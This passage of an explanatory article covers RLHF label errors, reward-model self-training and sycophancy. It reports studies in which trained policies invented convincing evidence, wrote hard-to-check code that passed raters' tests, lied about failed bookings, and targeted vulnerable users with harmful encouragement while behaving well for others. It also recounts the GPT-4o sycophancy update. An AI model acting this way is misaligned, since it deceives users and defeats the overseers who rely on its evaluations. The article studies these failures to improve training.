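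The model got no new outside labels during these rounds, so the improvement must have come from better use of what it had already learned. This is possible if a model can identify a good response more reliably than it can write one. Some versions need outside data to start. For example, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) first trains the model on selected examples of step-by-step judging and reasoning. The later rounds use only preference pairs that the model creates itself.

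*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple form of the loop, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. Suppose the policy gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. If the current policy is also the reference model and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, each round squares the odds, so the first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This improves the policy if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, its probability falls to 4% and nothing in the loop can reveal the mistake.

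The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes how a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and lets the policy exploit the judge's flaws. Meta-Rewarding addresses this by having the model also evaluate its own judgements and train on the better ones. It separately corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

A reward model can also train on its own scores while remaining separate from the policy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Flip Side of RLHF* with a method called SAVE. They gave a 3-billion-parameter reward model a small additional output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to each prompt. In every round, the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt. The researchers discarded responses that scored close to the predicted average, then trained the reward model to score the remaining responses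 higher if they were above that average and lower if they were below it. The policy then trained on the updated scores.

They measured the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, with two different policies supplying the responses:

| Reward model | Responses from Qwen2.5-3B | Responses from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on a fixed preference dataset | 76.4% | 76.4% |
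| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Highest-scoring response against the lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE with the actual average of the 16 scores | 69.0% | 68.6% |

SAVE gave small gains, which were larger when the policy changed during training than when it stayed frozen. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, the other settings Wang and colleagues tried averaged 76.4% to 76.6%, so part of that policy's gain could come from choosing the best settings.

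Such a loop can easily damage a reward model, as the last row shows. Using the actual average instead of the predicted one led to a drop of 7.7 points with one policy and 8.7 with the other. One likely reason is that some of the 16 responses nearly always score below their actual average, even when all of them are good, and training then teaches the reward model to score those lower. With a predicted average, all 16 can score above it, or all below it, and SAVE then skips the prompt.

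Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest can cause a similar error. In one case, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing them would train the reward model to widen a gap that reflects only wording. SAVE treated both answers as good because their scores were above the average of 5.375 it had predicted for this prompt.

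Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to train policies with either a frozen reward model or one that SAVE kept updating. This is close to the comparison missing from Gauthier and colleagues' work, except that SAVE's updates used no new outside labels. With Qwen3-4B, updating the reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.7% to 53.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 30.2% to 33.5%. A fresh policy trained on the finished reward model did slightly better, at 54.2% and 33.9%, just as restarting the policy helped in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. GPT-4.1-mini judged both benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues note that human evaluations would be stronger evidence.

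SAVE can't correct the reward model's confident errors. Suppose a long answer naming the wrong South African president scores 7, a short correct answer scores 4, and the predicted average is 5.5. SAVE will raise the wrong answer's score and lower the correct answer's score. A single reliable label on this pair would push the scores in the opposite direction.

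## When the people giving the labels are mistaken

New labels can't correct the raters' own mistakes. The harm from these mistakes depends on how many labels the developer collects and how strongly training optimizes the policy.

### A 60% preference for the wrong answer

Suppose raters compare two answers to the South African question. One explains confidently and at length that Jacob Zuma is still president, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa in a few words. Each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer. If the reward model learns whichever answer won more of its labels, it ranks the right answer first only when most of the labels happen to favour it:

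| Labels on this pair | Chance that most of them favour the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

If raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, a reward model trained on only a few labels may still rank the two answers correctly by luck, but one trained on many labels will almost certainly rank them incorrectly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer then scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the right one. This gap matches the raters' preferences exactly, so all the remaining error comes from the labels.

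Policy training can turn this mild preference into a strong one. Under the usual KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds in favour of the wrong answer by

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the wrong answer's share rises to 69% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If the starting model gives the wrong answer only 20% of the time, 16 samples will include it 97% of the time, and the reward model will pick it.

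Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They assume unlimited labels and exact policy training, so a shortage of data can't explain their results. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's responses agree with the user's false belief and the rest correct it. Training changes the share that agree by

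$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}},$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses of that kind. In the South African example, with $p = 20\%$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $m_{\text{agree}}$ is 57.7 times $m_{\text{correct}}$, and the share rises to about 94%. If the starting model gives the wrong answer only once in 10,000 attempts, the share stays below 1%. A model that already answers a question reliably is therefore much harder to push into error.

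The strength of each preference also matters. For example, raters might prefer each of nine wrong answers to the right one 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, absurd answer to it only 1% of the time. If the ten wrong answers are equally likely at first, their average score is slightly below the right answer's, so very light training makes wrong answers a little rarer. Stronger training makes them more common, because the absurd answer becomes rare and the other nine all score higher than the right one.

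Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice by using public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set where the user makes a mistake. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. But the experiment did not test the people who labelled the reward models' training data, so some of the bias could be reward-model error that fresh labels would correct.

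Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the South African example, a penalty of 0.41 points would be just enough to stop training from making the wrong answer more common. To apply the penalty, the developer needs information that the raters' labels don't contain to detect such agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty but don't train a policy with it. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief.

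### Raters with three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained on imperfect rewards would also mislead real people. They used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the policy chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests.

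Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Raters could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF. Three minutes is not enough to read a whole passage at an ordinary pace, so raters of the reading answers had to rely partly on the policy's argument.

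No fresh human labels entered the training. Wen and colleagues trained the policies with PPO against one of three fixed reward signals:

| Reward signal | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a reward model trained on earlier human judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading: a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
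| Programming: whether a program passed the two easiest tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. RLHF increased raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the policies' accuracy. Raters of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

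The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming policy wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed the raters' tests. One program passed all the tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to recognise as wrong.

Wen and colleagues didn't retrain the reward model on fresh labels from the same raters, but the raters' judgements of the trained policies suggest what would have happened. The raters accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers on the reading task, so a reward model retrained on these judgements would have kept rewarding many of the misleading arguments.

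A later test casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such policies. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the policy. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the text. More accurate human labels would not have removed this limit on what the reward model can represent.

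Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

They conclude that the missing text caused the original result. But when they used the shortened passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the change in prompting must have contributed too. Wen and colleagues had told them that the omission was deliberate, because real raters often can't check everything either.

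Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how often raters accept wrong answers from the corrected policy. They also didn't rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one, where the software had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions. The 2024 results are still good evidence that a policy trained on a poor reward can mislead rushed raters, but much weaker evidence about how often standard RLHF has this effect.

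### New feedback in every round from users who can be misled

The second 2024 experiment did use fresh labels in every round. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest policy talked to the users, and another language model rated its responses as a user might. The policy then trained on those ratings using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual good and bad examples without needing pairs.

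This method has no reward model, so there were no reward-model errors to exploit. Any harm that a user rewarded was label error, and the labels were always about the current policy. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Why a user might reward a bad response | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user discusses a personal problem | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
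| A user asks for help with a booking | The user can't see that the booking failed | To claim that it had succeeded |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful | The user enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | The user wants agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through safety training and rarely behaved this way at the start, except when users asked about trying something harmful. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

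Williams and colleagues then made only some users vulnerable in the conversations about personal problems. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to give it to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Each conversation began with background about the user, and the policy learned to use this to tell the gullible 2% of users from the 98% who would object to responses encouraging harmful habits. The policy didn't give the 98% such responses, so their ratings did little to discourage the behavior. A policy that treated all users alike would have lost approval by encouraging harmful habits. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same mix of users would supply ten times as many examples of whom to target. Real conversations may contain weaker clues, although Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on telling the policy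 directly that a user was gullible.

They tried two kinds of mitigation. The first was to mix preference data about safe and helpful behaviour into every round. Even at up to 75% of the training examples, these data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the policy's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy scored no differently from the starting model on those tests, even without the added data.

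The second mitigation was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from learning to lie about failed bookings, but users still disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to talk them out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, partly because of cost and ethical problems. The simulated users' feedback depended on their prompts, so the results show what such feedback can teach a policy but not how common it is. OpenAI's experience the following year gives some evidence from a real product.

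### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the updated model sometimes validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

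OpenAI published two explanations with different emphases. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes the company had made at once, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

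One of these changes was to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user votes can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. This account is more cautious than Lambert's, in which the votes outweighed the rest of the reward. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. The company published no results from removing one change at a time, so it is impossible to say how much the votes contributed.

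OpenAI's release checks did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, which try an update on a small group of users. Some expert testers sensed that something was off but did not identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

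The company released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called wrong. Its A/B tests measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the results depended partly on the same kind of judgement that had helped to train the model. The expert testers were a different source of judgement, and their unease was the best warning the company had.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. The earlier account promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Neither account includes evidence that these plans worked.

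The episode isn't a direct test of fresh labelling, because OpenAI didn't disclose which model versions users had voted on. It suggests that the same users can give different answers depending on how and when they are asked. Brief tests had favoured the update, but the problem became clear over two days of wider use, as OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own internal signals.

### How better labels can help

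Some labelling mistakes can be prevented. When OpenAI's summariser learned to copy in 2019, the raters had used a shortcut that better training and clearer instructions could discourage. Improving the raters can also determine whether collecting more labels makes the result better or worse. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, a majority vote chooses it 68% of the time. If training raises each rater's chance of being right to 70%, the majority is right 84% of the time. These figures assume that the raters make independent mistakes, and a vote won't help if they all believe the same false claim.

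In an extra experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only when its reading answer was right or its program passed every test. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions. Accuracy rose, and on a sample of 160 questions, the raters' tendency to accept wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This result supports paying for careful labels, but Wen and colleagues consider such judgements too expensive for large-scale training.

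AI models could reduce the work of careful checking, for example by finding errors or suggesting answers to raters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest benefit. An AI model was right on 68.9% of items, and passing the less certain items to people raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even knowing exactly when to trust the people would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The method gained so little because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

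When the AI was unsure, showing people its suggestions raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions rather than catching the AI's mistakes.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a larger experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks from six fields. People and AI models made different mistakes often enough that combining their judgements could, in principle, help. But with the kinds of help tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy improved. Other methods of combining human and AI judgements added little, on average, to the better source alone.

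In RLHF, the type of labeling error can matter as much as the number of errors. Suppose an assistant model fixes ten random mistakes in a batch of labels but persuades raters to accept five confident falsehoods. The labels are more accurate overall, but the new mistakes all favor confident falsehoods. A policy can learn to exploit a consistent error like this, whereas random mistakes mostly slow its improvement. The risk is greater if the assistant and the policy are similar models, because the assistant may miss the falsehoods that the policy tends to produce.

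Raters can also wait to give feedback until they know more about the outcome. A user who has just been told that a flight is booked will probably give a thumbs-up, but would give a different rating after arriving at the airport without a ticket. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this idea by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. In three tasks where an AI model advised users, and in experiments with people, training on this feedback led to advice that served users better than training on immediate feedback did, and user satisfaction stayed high.

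The simulation has to predict the consequences correctly, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple one may not capture complicated events over a long period. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem but delays the labels. If users rate advice a month after receiving it, the developer may already have replaced the policy that gave it. The labels would be better informed, but less representative of what the current policy writes.
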